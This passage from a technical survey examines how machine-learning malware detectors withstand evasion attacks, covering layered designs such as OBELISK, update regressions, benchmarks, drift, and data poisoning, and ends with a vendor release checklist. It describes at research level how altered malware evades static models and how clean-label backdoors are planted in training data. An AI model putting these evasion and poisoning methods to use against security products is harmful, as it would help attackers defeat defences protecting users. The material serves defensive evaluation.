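Most of the attack success rates reported so far come from tests on a single model. A common objection is that a product's other layers may still stop a file that evades the model. Apruzzese and colleagues call a model "merely a single component" of a larger system. Transfer attacks on commercial engines have low evasion rates, which is consistent with this objection.

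*PhantomCall* (2026) provides more evidence for the objection. It describes an attack that adds functions to a program along with calls to them. The attack's developers used antivirus products freshly installed in April 2026 to scan 5,029 altered files that had each evaded one of two research models. Bitdefender missed 14% of the files, Norton 17% and Microsoft Defender 18%. ClamAV, which uses only signatures, missed 74%.

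*PhantomCall* attributes the gap to layered detection, including behavioural analysis. But the products scanned the files without running them, so behavioural analysis can't have contributed. The comparison also gives no miss rates for the unaltered files, which came from a public repository that vendors probably know well. The attack was aimed at the research models, so the results can't show how well a product would withstand an attacker who had studied all its layers.

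### OBELISK and its 37 configurations

To test that, researchers need a system whose layers they can inspect and attack separately. Ponte and colleagues published one in September 2026, the working system described in the first section, under the name OBELISK. It has three layers:

- 236 public malware signatures, plus a list of 2,648 known Windows files that it always clears;
- a boosted-tree model that uses static features;
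- a behaviour model, which is a neural network that reads reports from an emulator.

The standard configuration uses a single threshold, so the static model can block files but not clear them. The other 36 configurations filter early, using two thresholds set by a single number, δ. The static model clears a file if its estimated probability of malware is δ or less, and blocks the file if the estimate is 1 − δ or more. The researchers tried 12 values of δ, from 0.0001 to about 0.037, in each of three designs.

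The designs differ in their training data. If the early layers classify most files, the later models might only need to train on the rest. This saves a lot of time, because designs that train on every report need at least 100 hours, mostly for emulation.

| Design | Static model can clear files | Training data for static model | Training data for behaviour model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | 100,212 files | 67,611 reports |
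| OBV1 | Yes | 100,212 files | 67,611 reports |
| OBV2 | Yes | 79,319 files | 67,611 reports |
| OBV3 | Yes | 79,319 files | 3,373 to 59,461 reports, depending on δ |

The researchers altered 700 malicious files by adding content that never runs. The detector's first two layers are signatures and a static model. One attacker has access to neither, one to only the signatures, one to only the static model, and one to both. The two attackers without the static model prepare their files using a public model as a substitute. None of the four knows the thresholds or has access to the behaviour model.

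Each attacker had several altered versions of a file, and the researchers counted the file as detected only if OBELISK stopped every version. This worst-case measure is sensible because a real attacker whose first version fails can try another. If two methods each get 20 of 100 files past a detector, and the two groups of files don't overlap, the detection rate is 80% against each method alone but 60% in the worst case.

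### What the signatures and the behaviour model stopped

In the standard configuration, signatures stopped about 75% of the attacks when the attacker didn't have them, even if the attacker had the static model. They stopped about 25% when the attacker had the signatures.

The higher figure is partly accidental. The attacks borrowed content from harmless programs, and some of it matched a malware signature once it was inside another file, so adding it exposed the malware. An attacker who had the signatures could avoid such content. One without them might still happen to borrow from a safer source, since one of the two sources in the study never triggered a signature.

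The lower figure is close to what the signatures catch without an attack. They correctly flagged about 13% of the unaltered test files, or a little over a quarter of the malware. Against an informed attacker, they seem to stop little beyond the malware they already recognised. A vendor's collection would be far larger than 236 signatures and should recognise more. But attackers can often extract signatures from customers' machines, so a defender shouldn't count on the 75%.

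The behaviour model was less accurate than the static model to begin with, and it helped against attacks only when the researchers trained it on all the reports. After training on just 3,373, it stopped almost none of the attacks that had passed the first two layers, even though content that never runs shouldn't change what a program does.

### How early filtering helps the attacker

OBV3 was the least robust of the four designs under attack, although the version with the highest δ did well on ordinary files. That version detected about 96% of unaltered malware at a false positive rate of about 1%, and it was the fastest configuration to train and among the fastest to use.

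With δ at 0.037, the static model clears any file it gives less than a 3.7% probability of being malware. An attacker who gets a malicious file's score below that threshold evades the whole system, much as a malicious attachment could get through Gmail if Magika misclassified it.

A smaller δ gives the attacker a lower score to reach, but the detector was most robust at about 0.003 to 0.005, not at the smallest values. This is probably because δ also sets the threshold for blocking. At 0.0001, the static model blocks only files that it scores as at least 99.99% likely to be malware, which leaves most of the detection to the weaker behaviour model. A vendor could avoid this by setting the two thresholds separately.

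At a δ of about 0.003, OBV3's worst-case detection rate averaged less than 10% below the standard configuration's. Ponte and colleagues recommend this version to users who have no overriding need for speed or robustness.

### The cost of sending every file on

The standard configuration was the most robust against almost every attacker, but it took at least four seconds per file on average, about ten times as long as most other configurations. The final verdict on nearly half the test files came from the behaviour model, and emulating those files accounts for almost all of the running time.

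The average wait would probably be longer in practice, because nearly all the files on a customer's computer are harmless, compared with just over half of the test files. For programs that aren't on the list of known files, it could approach the eight seconds that emulation takes.

Antivirus products do make users wait this long, but only for some files. Microsoft says Defender can hold a suspicious file for 10 seconds by default, or up to 60 if an administrator allows it, while the cloud service checks it. Microsoft's *Detonating a bad rabbit* (2017) reports that software on the customer's machine classified the vast majority of scanned files and rarely used the cloud. Delaying every unfamiliar program might be acceptable on a mail server, but it would hardly be acceptable on a laptop.

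Attacks also slow the system down, even when they fail. Added content makes files larger, so extracting their static features takes longer. An altered file that gets past the first two layers then goes to the much slower emulator, which takes up time even if the behaviour model catches the file.

An attacker might deliberately send many such files to overload the emulator. Ponte and colleagues leave that for future work, but *A Panda?* (2020) tested a similar attack on image classifiers that save time by stopping early on easy pictures. Altered pictures removed 90 to 100% of the benefit of stopping early and made the classifiers 1.5 to 5 times slower in a typical deployment. Adversarial training gave only limited protection.

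### Earlier results from the same group

Layers appeared more effective in an earlier system from the group, *SLIFER* (Ponte, Trizna and colleagues, 2024), which combined signatures, two static models and a behaviour model. The researchers attacked one of the static models, a boosted-tree model, by adding sections to 1,000 malicious files, and 388 evaded it. The full system still detected 86% of those 388. It detected 76% without the behaviour model and 71% without the signatures.

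The other layers therefore caught most of the files that had evaded the tree model. But the attacker in this test did not try to avoid the signatures, and the OBELISK results suggest that this matters a great deal.

About half of the altered malware files that SLIFER missed got through because the analysis crashed, and SLIFER treats files it can't analyse as harmless. Treating these files as malicious would have raised detection of the altered malware from 86% to 93%. But the emulator also fails on many harmless programs, and in one collection the change would have raised the false positive rate from about 6% to 26%. The OBELISK tests don't cover this weakness because they excluded files that failed during processing, whereas a product has to either allow or block them.

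In a later paper, *Demystifying the Role of Rule-based Detection in AI Systems*, Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2025) trained static models only on files that signatures hadn't settled. Together with the signatures, these models resisted attacks better than models trained on all the files. This seems at first to contradict OBELISK, where training on less data didn't improve robustness and OBV3, which used the least data, did worst.

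The two results are compatible, because the 2025 study compared a system that had signatures with models that had none. The signatures could account for the whole improvement, and the researchers attribute most of it to them. Every OBELISK configuration has signatures, so OBELISK is a better test of the training data.

The 2025 signatures also wrongly flagged about 0.9% of harmless files, far too many for a product, and no adjustment to the model could reduce that rate. For OBELISK, the researchers discarded every signature that flagged a harmless training file, which left only 236.

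### How far the OBELISK results apply

Ponte and colleagues used transfer attacks for all these results because querying the complete system would have taken too long. The system is therefore probably less robust than they measured.

The researchers argue that this strengthens their comparison between configurations, but that claim is less certain because none of their attacks targeted the behaviour model, which the standard configuration relies on more than the others do. An attack on program behaviour might therefore remove much of the standard configuration's advantage. *Tarallo*, the attack on behaviour sequences mentioned earlier, is one such attack, and it left the malware's original behaviour intact in 89% of cases.

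The data are also old, with malware from January and April 2022 and static features from 2018. The researchers compared the configurations at a false positive rate of about 1%, so the ranking could change at the much lower rates that products need.

Commercial products have defences that OBELISK lacks. According to Microsoft, Defender monitors a program's behaviour after it starts and scans the memory it uses. These defences could stop malware that had passed every earlier check, although it might already have done some damage.

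### When another layer counts as a repair

Another layer makes up for a weak model if it stops the files that evade the model and still does so once the attacker knows about the layer. A vendor can test this by measuring how many altered files that evade the static model are stopped by the other layers. It should then repeat the attack with an attacker who has those layers too. OBELISK's signatures do well in the first test but lose most of their benefit in the second. They require few resources and are worth keeping, but a vendor that relied on them would be hiding the static model's weakness. The behaviour model, trained on all the reports, is at best a partial repair, and nobody has run the second test on it.

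Rearranging the layers won't fix the detector if the weak model can still clear files by itself. A vendor that needs the speed could let only a model that is harder to mislead clear files this way. A monotone model with suitable features might work, though it would probably clear fewer harmless files and send more to the emulator. Ponte and colleagues didn't test this arrangement.

Layers also need different weaknesses. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) found that no single defence worked against both attacks that change feature values and attacks that change real programs. It proposes training a separate detector against each kind and flagging a file if either detector does, but leaves testing this to future work. If each detector wrongly flagged one harmless file in 10,000, the pair could wrongly flag two. The vendor would have to raise both thresholds to compensate.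 The combination would be a repair only if it still caught more altered malware than a single detector with the same false positive rate.

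## Releasing and maintaining a repaired model

A repaired model that stops adversarial malware may also block legitimate programs that the old model allowed, or miss malware that it caught. The next routine update may also undo the model's resistance to attack. Measuring the attack success rate after the repair doesn't detect these problems, so a vendor has to test for them separately.

### Counting false alarms

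Harmless files vastly outnumber malicious ones on customers' machines, so even a low false positive rate can produce more false alarms than correct ones. For example, if a product scans 1,000,000 harmless files and 1,000 malicious ones, and detects 95% of the malware, it raises 950 correct alarms. Any false positive rate above 0.095% would produce more false alarms than that.

| False positive rate | False alarms | Correct alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
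|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 950 | 8.7% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 950 | 48.7% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 950 | 90.5% |

A repair that raised the false-positive rate from 0.01% to 0.1% would hardly change overall accuracy, but about half of all alarms would then be wrong. At the 1% rate common in research, more than nine in ten alarms would be wrong.

The table is optimistic because it assumes detection stays at 95%, whereas a stricter threshold normally lowers detection. Kozak, Demetrio and colleagues (2024), in *Updating Windows Malware Detectors*, measured this for a boosted-tree model trained on files from 2018 and earlier. The model detected 91% of ordinary malware at a false positive rate of 1%, 52% at 0.1% and only 37% at 0.01%. A vendor therefore has to compare repairs at the false positive rate the product will use.

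By the 3/n rule given earlier, a vendor would need to test about 30,000 harmless files without a false alarm to support a claim that the false-alarm rate is below 0.01%. Kozak and colleagues set their thresholds on 24,202 harmless files, so their strictest threshold depends on about two of them.

### Detections lost in an update

A regression is a file that the old version of a detector judged correctly and the updated version gets wrong. The overall detection rate can hide regressions, because it shows only the balance of gains and losses:

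change in detection rate = share of malware newly detected − share newly missed.

Suppose an update raises detections from 900 to 920 out of 1,000 malicious files. It may have lost 10 detections and gained 30, or lost 60 and gained 80. Customers could be worse off in the second case if the 60 files it now misses are still in circulation.

*Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues, 2025) reports that regressions are common in Android detectors. The researchers updated a neural network with each new three months of apps, using 75,000 apps from 2017 to 2019. When they trained it only on the newest apps, it stopped detecting an average of 3.2% of the malware in the test files with each update. Some linear models stopped detecting more than 6%. The network also began to flag about 0.5% of harmless apps that it had previously passed, a rate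 too high for any product.

To reduce these losses, Ghiani and colleagues added a penalty to the training. The new model minimises, roughly,

classification error + λ × sum of w × ½(new output − old output)²,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty and w is 1.5 for files that the old model judged correctly and 1 for the rest. The new model can still change its verdicts, but changing a correct one costs more. Losses fell from 3.2% to 1.1% per update, with almost no change in the detection rate. On a larger collection, they fell from 2.9% to 1.8%, but the detection rate dropped from 84.9% to 81.3%.

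Retraining on all the old and new apps worked better than the penalty on the larger collection, where it lost only 0.5% per update and detected 92.3%. The penalty is therefore mainly useful to a vendor that lacks the resources to keep retraining on every app it has collected.

An update can also lose robustness on particular files. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) found that updated image classifiers could be more robust on average and still misjudge adversarial examples that the old versions had classified correctly. An antivirus vendor can check for this by keeping the altered malware that earlier versions caught and scanning it again with each new version.

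### EXE-scanner, an add-on that keeps the old model

Kozak and colleagues left the old model in place so that none of its detections were lost. Their add-on, EXE-scanner, is a second boosted-tree model that checks only the files the old model labels harmless. They trained it on 100,000 harmless files and 119,411 altered malicious ones. They left out ordinary malware because the old model should already catch it.

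They compared the add-on with two forms of adversarial training. One continued training the old model on the add-on's training files, and the other trained a new model from scratch on those files and the original data. The table gives results at three false positive rates. Lost detections are out of 16,323 malicious test files, which include both ordinary and altered malware.

| Detector | Altered malware detected: 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | Detections lost: 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
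|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 91.2% | 52.4% | 31.9% | – | – | – |
| Old model with EXE-scanner | 97.3% | 78.0% | 71.1% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old model, trained further | 97.8% | 64.7% | 38.0% | 31 | 64 | 242 |
| New model from scratch | 98.2% | 87.0% | 32.3% | 169 | 630 | 2,305 |

At a 1% false-positive rate, the new model looks like the best repair, but at 0.01% it was hardly better than the old model against altered malware. It also missed 2,305 of the old model's roughly 5,300 detections at that rate. Its overall detection rate fell only from 32.6% to 31.5%, because it caught about 2,100 files that the old model had missed. A vendor that looked only at the overall rate would have missed almost all of this change in which files were detected.

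EXE-scanner keeps every malicious verdict from the old model, so it can't lose detections or correct the old model's false alarms. It added no false alarms of its own in this test, but that was because Kozak and colleagues set its threshold on the same harmless files to keep the combined system's false positive rate equal to the old model's.

Newer files, from 2022 to 2024, gave a fairer test. With the thresholds unchanged, EXE-scanner again added no false alarms, but it barely improved detection of altered malware, which rose from 69.6% to 69.7% at the threshold originally set for a 1% false-alarm rate and from 26.2% to 28.6% at the strictest threshold. Further training raised detection to 77.9% at the loosest threshold but lowered it at the two stricter ones. The new model did far worse, detecting only 7.8% of the altered malware at the middle threshold.

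Those tests used the same attacks as the training, which is the weakness that *Phantomware* criticised. Kozak and colleagues also ran seven of the attacks directly against the combined system. It detected 99% of the files altered by one attack, but only 18% and 39% of those altered by two versions of MAB-Malware. The add-on therefore gives little protection against a strong attack tool that can query it.

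The add-on EXE-scanner may still help a commercial product against known attacks. Kozak and colleagues combined it with the verdicts of ten leading engines on VirusTotal. The engines detected 76% to 97% of the altered malware on their own and 89% to 98% with the add-on. At its strictest threshold, the add-on caused no new false alarms among the test files.

A vendor could use such an add-on as a stopgap while preparing a better model. The vendor would need to test it carefully on large legitimate programs, because EXE-scanner relies partly on traces such as a file's total size and number of sections. Kozak and colleagues warn that a large harmless program could trigger it.

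### Accuracy, age, robustness and speed

A vendor replacing its model altogether has to weigh several qualities at once. EXE-Bench, the July 2026 benchmark whose robustness results appeared earlier, gives each of its 30 static detectors four scores between 0 and 1:

- accuracy on test files from the same period as the training files;
- accuracy on later files, from January 2019 to April 2022;
- robustness against attacks of increasing size;
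- speed on an ordinary processor, because customers' machines often have no graphics card suitable for running large models.

Ponte and colleagues trained all the detectors on about 600,000 files from 2017 or earlier. They calculate the speed score as e⁻ᵗ, where t is the average time per file in seconds. The overall score is the plain average of the four scores. The table shows the two leading detectors and a selection of the others.

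| Detector | Accuracy | Later files | Robustness | Speed | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Network reading the first 100 KB | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| The same network, voting over fixed chunks | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| The same network, voting over thinned copies | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.56 |
| MalConv | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.67 |
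| Network detecting short byte sequences | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.06 | 0.92 | 0.66 |

A model's accuracy at release is a poor guide to how well it will perform on later files or resist attacks. MalConv matched the boosted trees on files from the training period but did much worse on later ones. The network that detects short byte sequences was more stable over time than MalConv but had almost no resistance to attacks, so a model that stays accurate on new files isn't necessarily robust.

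The clearest conflict is between speed and the certificates that smoothing provides. Judging by its score, the network that votes over thinned copies takes about three seconds per file, compared with about 0.02 seconds for the same network without voting. The boosted trees take about 0.14 seconds, mostly to extract features, and lead on the other three measures. They are a sensible starting point for a static detector, though the benchmark doesn't show that they are robust enough for a product.

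The overall score depends heavily on giving each quality equal weight. High speed can make up for almost no robustness, as it does for the network that detects short byte sequences. When Ponte and colleagues left speed out of the average, the network that votes over thinned copies rose from 22nd place to 4th. A vendor should set a minimum for each quality before averaging the scores.

EXE-Bench also leaves out adversarial training. Ponte and colleagues considered it too computationally demanding, since the fastest published method for raw-byte models had taken 5.7 days on fewer than half as many files, so the benchmark can't show whether a retrained network would outperform the boosted trees. It doesn't count regressions either. Only the six detectors without smoothing run at a fixed false positive rate of 1%, while the other 24 decide by majority vote. A vendor would have to repeat the comparison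 at a much lower false positive rate.

### Why the repair has to be repeated

Concept drift is the change in malware and harmless software over time, which makes a trained model less accurate. It explains much of the gap between the first two scores in EXE-Bench, although the later files also came from a different collection. Some drift is deliberate. According to *Trident* (2026), malware developers often submit early versions of their programs to public scanning services to see whether antivirus products detect them.

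Some models degrade slowly under drift. The boosted-tree models of Joyce and colleagues remained accurate on files that first appeared 1 to 12 weeks after the newest training file. EXE-Bench tested detectors on files more than a year newer than their training data, and the best scores rose and fell between periods instead of declining steadily. Ponte and colleagues point out that some periods contained few files and that malware authors can forge the dates the study used.

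A vendor could retrain on a fixed schedule or wait until incoming files look statistically different from the training data. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) compares both policies with never retraining, and treats waiting for such a change as a way to retrain less often. Both policies need correct labels for new files. The usual way to get them is active learning, in which experts label the files that seem most informative, but *Trident* describes this as slow and costly.

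Updating a model on new files alone saves work but can make it worse at detecting older malware. *MADAR* (2025) describes how an attacker could exploit this by reusing old malware, perhaps slightly modified, once the model no longer detects it. Including a selection of older files in each update reduces the risk.

Routine updates can also undo adversarial training. McFadden and colleagues updated their hardened Android detectors on newly labelled apps, which restored the accuracy lost to drift but reduced robustness, because ordinary new apps don't contain the changes that the detectors had been trained to resist. The researchers preserved both accuracy and robustness by using the newly collected malware to attack the current model at every update, then adding the versions that evaded detection to the training data.

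The vendor also has to update the attacks used in training, because a hardened model is much weaker against kinds of changes it wasn't trained on. A detector that adapts automatically to drift doesn't solve this either. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* examines one such detector, which its designers had tested only on unaltered files, and warns that robustness learned from older malware may not carry over to newer malware.

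### Poisoned training files

Retraining requires a steady supply of new files, and an attacker who plants some of them can poison the next model. Hoffman (2021), in *Making AI Work for Cyber Defense*, pointed out that vendors share data sources such as VirusTotal, so one attacker might affect several products. Hoffman mentioned a reported case in which someone uploaded mutated ransomware to VirusTotal, possibly to poison the data.

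An attacker can poison a model with harmless files as well as malicious ones. Kozák and Jureček (2025), in *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks*, altered harmless programs so that detectors would flag them. Depending on the tool and the target model, this worked for between 16% and 98% of the programs. Such files can cause false alarms directly, and they can also poison a vendor's next model if the vendor collects them, correctly labelled as harmless, and trains on them.

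To measure the effect on training, the researchers replaced 10% of a boosted-tree model's 30,000 training files with altered ones. At a false positive rate of 1%, the model detected 83.9% of ordinary malware after training with altered harmless files and 86.1% after training with altered malware. In tests with single attack tools and much smaller training sets, detection ranged from 59.6% to 63.8%, compared with 62.4% without altered files, so some of the altered files may have improved detection.

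This kind of poisoning resembles adversarial training, which also adds altered malware with its correct label, so a vendor can't simply discard every altered file. Kozák and Jureček list possible defences, including removing files that lie far from the trusted data, using features that are harder to manipulate, and combining several models. They didn't test these defences, and they cite an earlier attack designed to evade the removal of distant files. That attack succeeded 91% of the time with 15% of the training data poisoned.

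#### Backdoors that pass the label check

A backdoor is a more targeted form of poisoning. The updated model works normally on ordinary files but passes any malware that carries a particular hidden mark. In a clean-label backdoor, the planted files are harmless, so checking their labels doesn't expose them. In *RAMP*, Xin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) strengthened this attack by planting harmless programs that looked malicious to the current model. Because these programs also carried the mark, the model learned to treat the mark as a sign of a harmless file.

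The researchers updated two raw-byte networks on 32,000 files, 1% of them supplied by the attacker. The marked malware then evaded MalConv between 65% and 73% of the time on average, depending on the version of the attack, compared with 5% when the planted files had only the mark. It evaded the other network only about 14% of the time. With more elaborate marks from earlier work, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time in five of eight tests. Accuracy on ordinary files changed by less than 0.3 percentage points in the main tests, so a normal release test would not have revealed the backdoor.

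Xin and colleagues tried three general defences against backdoors:

- One looks for files whose verdict stays unusually constant when the tester adds other content. It missed all the marked files, even at a setting that rejected 5% of clean ones.
- Another removes parts of the network that clean files rarely activate, then retrains the rest. It lowered the attack success rate by only about seven points, from 95% to 89% in MalConv.
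- The last tries to isolate planted files during training because models usually learn them unusually fast. It found none of the 320 planted files in one test and eight in the other, and it left both models at or near the accuracy of guessing.

The attack requires the current model's scores, which products don't always reveal, and Xin and colleagues tested it only on raw-byte networks. To supply the same 1% of a ten-million-file update, an attacker would need the vendor to accept 100,000 files. Limiting how many training files come from any one source would make this harder, though an attacker could use many accounts. A vendor could also clear unused parts of files before training and scanning, which might remove some marks. Xin and colleagues didn't test either measure.

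### On the customer's machine or in the cloud

A vendor can repair a cloud model for all connected customers at once, and can withdraw the repair just as quickly if it causes false alarms. When the model runs on customers' machines, an update has to reach each machine. Cylance's repair, for example, reached the cloud first. Checking and distributing a new model could take much longer than retraining it. The boosted trees in EXE-Bench took four minutes to train once their features were ready.

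A local model is also easier to copy. Hoffman cites a 2021 report by the security company Recorded Future that a Chinese military unit was buying foreign antivirus products, probably to find ways past them. Keeping the model in the cloud prevents direct copying and lets the vendor watch for suspicious series of queries. But it doesn't prevent transfer attacks, as Kaspersky's test showed.

Local models are still necessary because a computer may be offline when somebody opens a malicious file from a USB drive. They also avoid the delay of a cloud check and don't require customers to upload private files. But a computer that stays offline doesn't receive repairs, so it may run a vulnerable model long after the vendor has fixed it.

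Most vendors therefore need both a local model and a cloud model. The local model should be fast and should resist an attacker who has a copy of it, because the vendor can't keep it secret. The cloud model can be larger and change more often. The vendor also has to decide what the product does when the local model can't classify a file confidently and the cloud is unreachable. If the product always allows the file, malware can avoid the cloud model by waiting for the computer to go offline.

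### A release checklist

Before releasing a repaired model, a vendor should:

- set the threshold at the false positive rate the product will use, then confirm it on separate, recent harmless files and record how many there were;
- compare the old and new versions file by file, counting lost detections and new false alarms separately, with a special check on operating-system files;
- attack the new model directly, including with changes left out of its training, and rescan altered malware that earlier versions caught;
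- test it on files newer than all its training data;
- measure its speed on the kind of computer that customers own;
- record the source of every training file and limit the share that any one source can supply;
- run it beside the old version without letting it block files, then release it to a small group of customers first;
- keep the old version ready to restore;
- repeat these checks at every later update, with new adversarial examples made against the current model.
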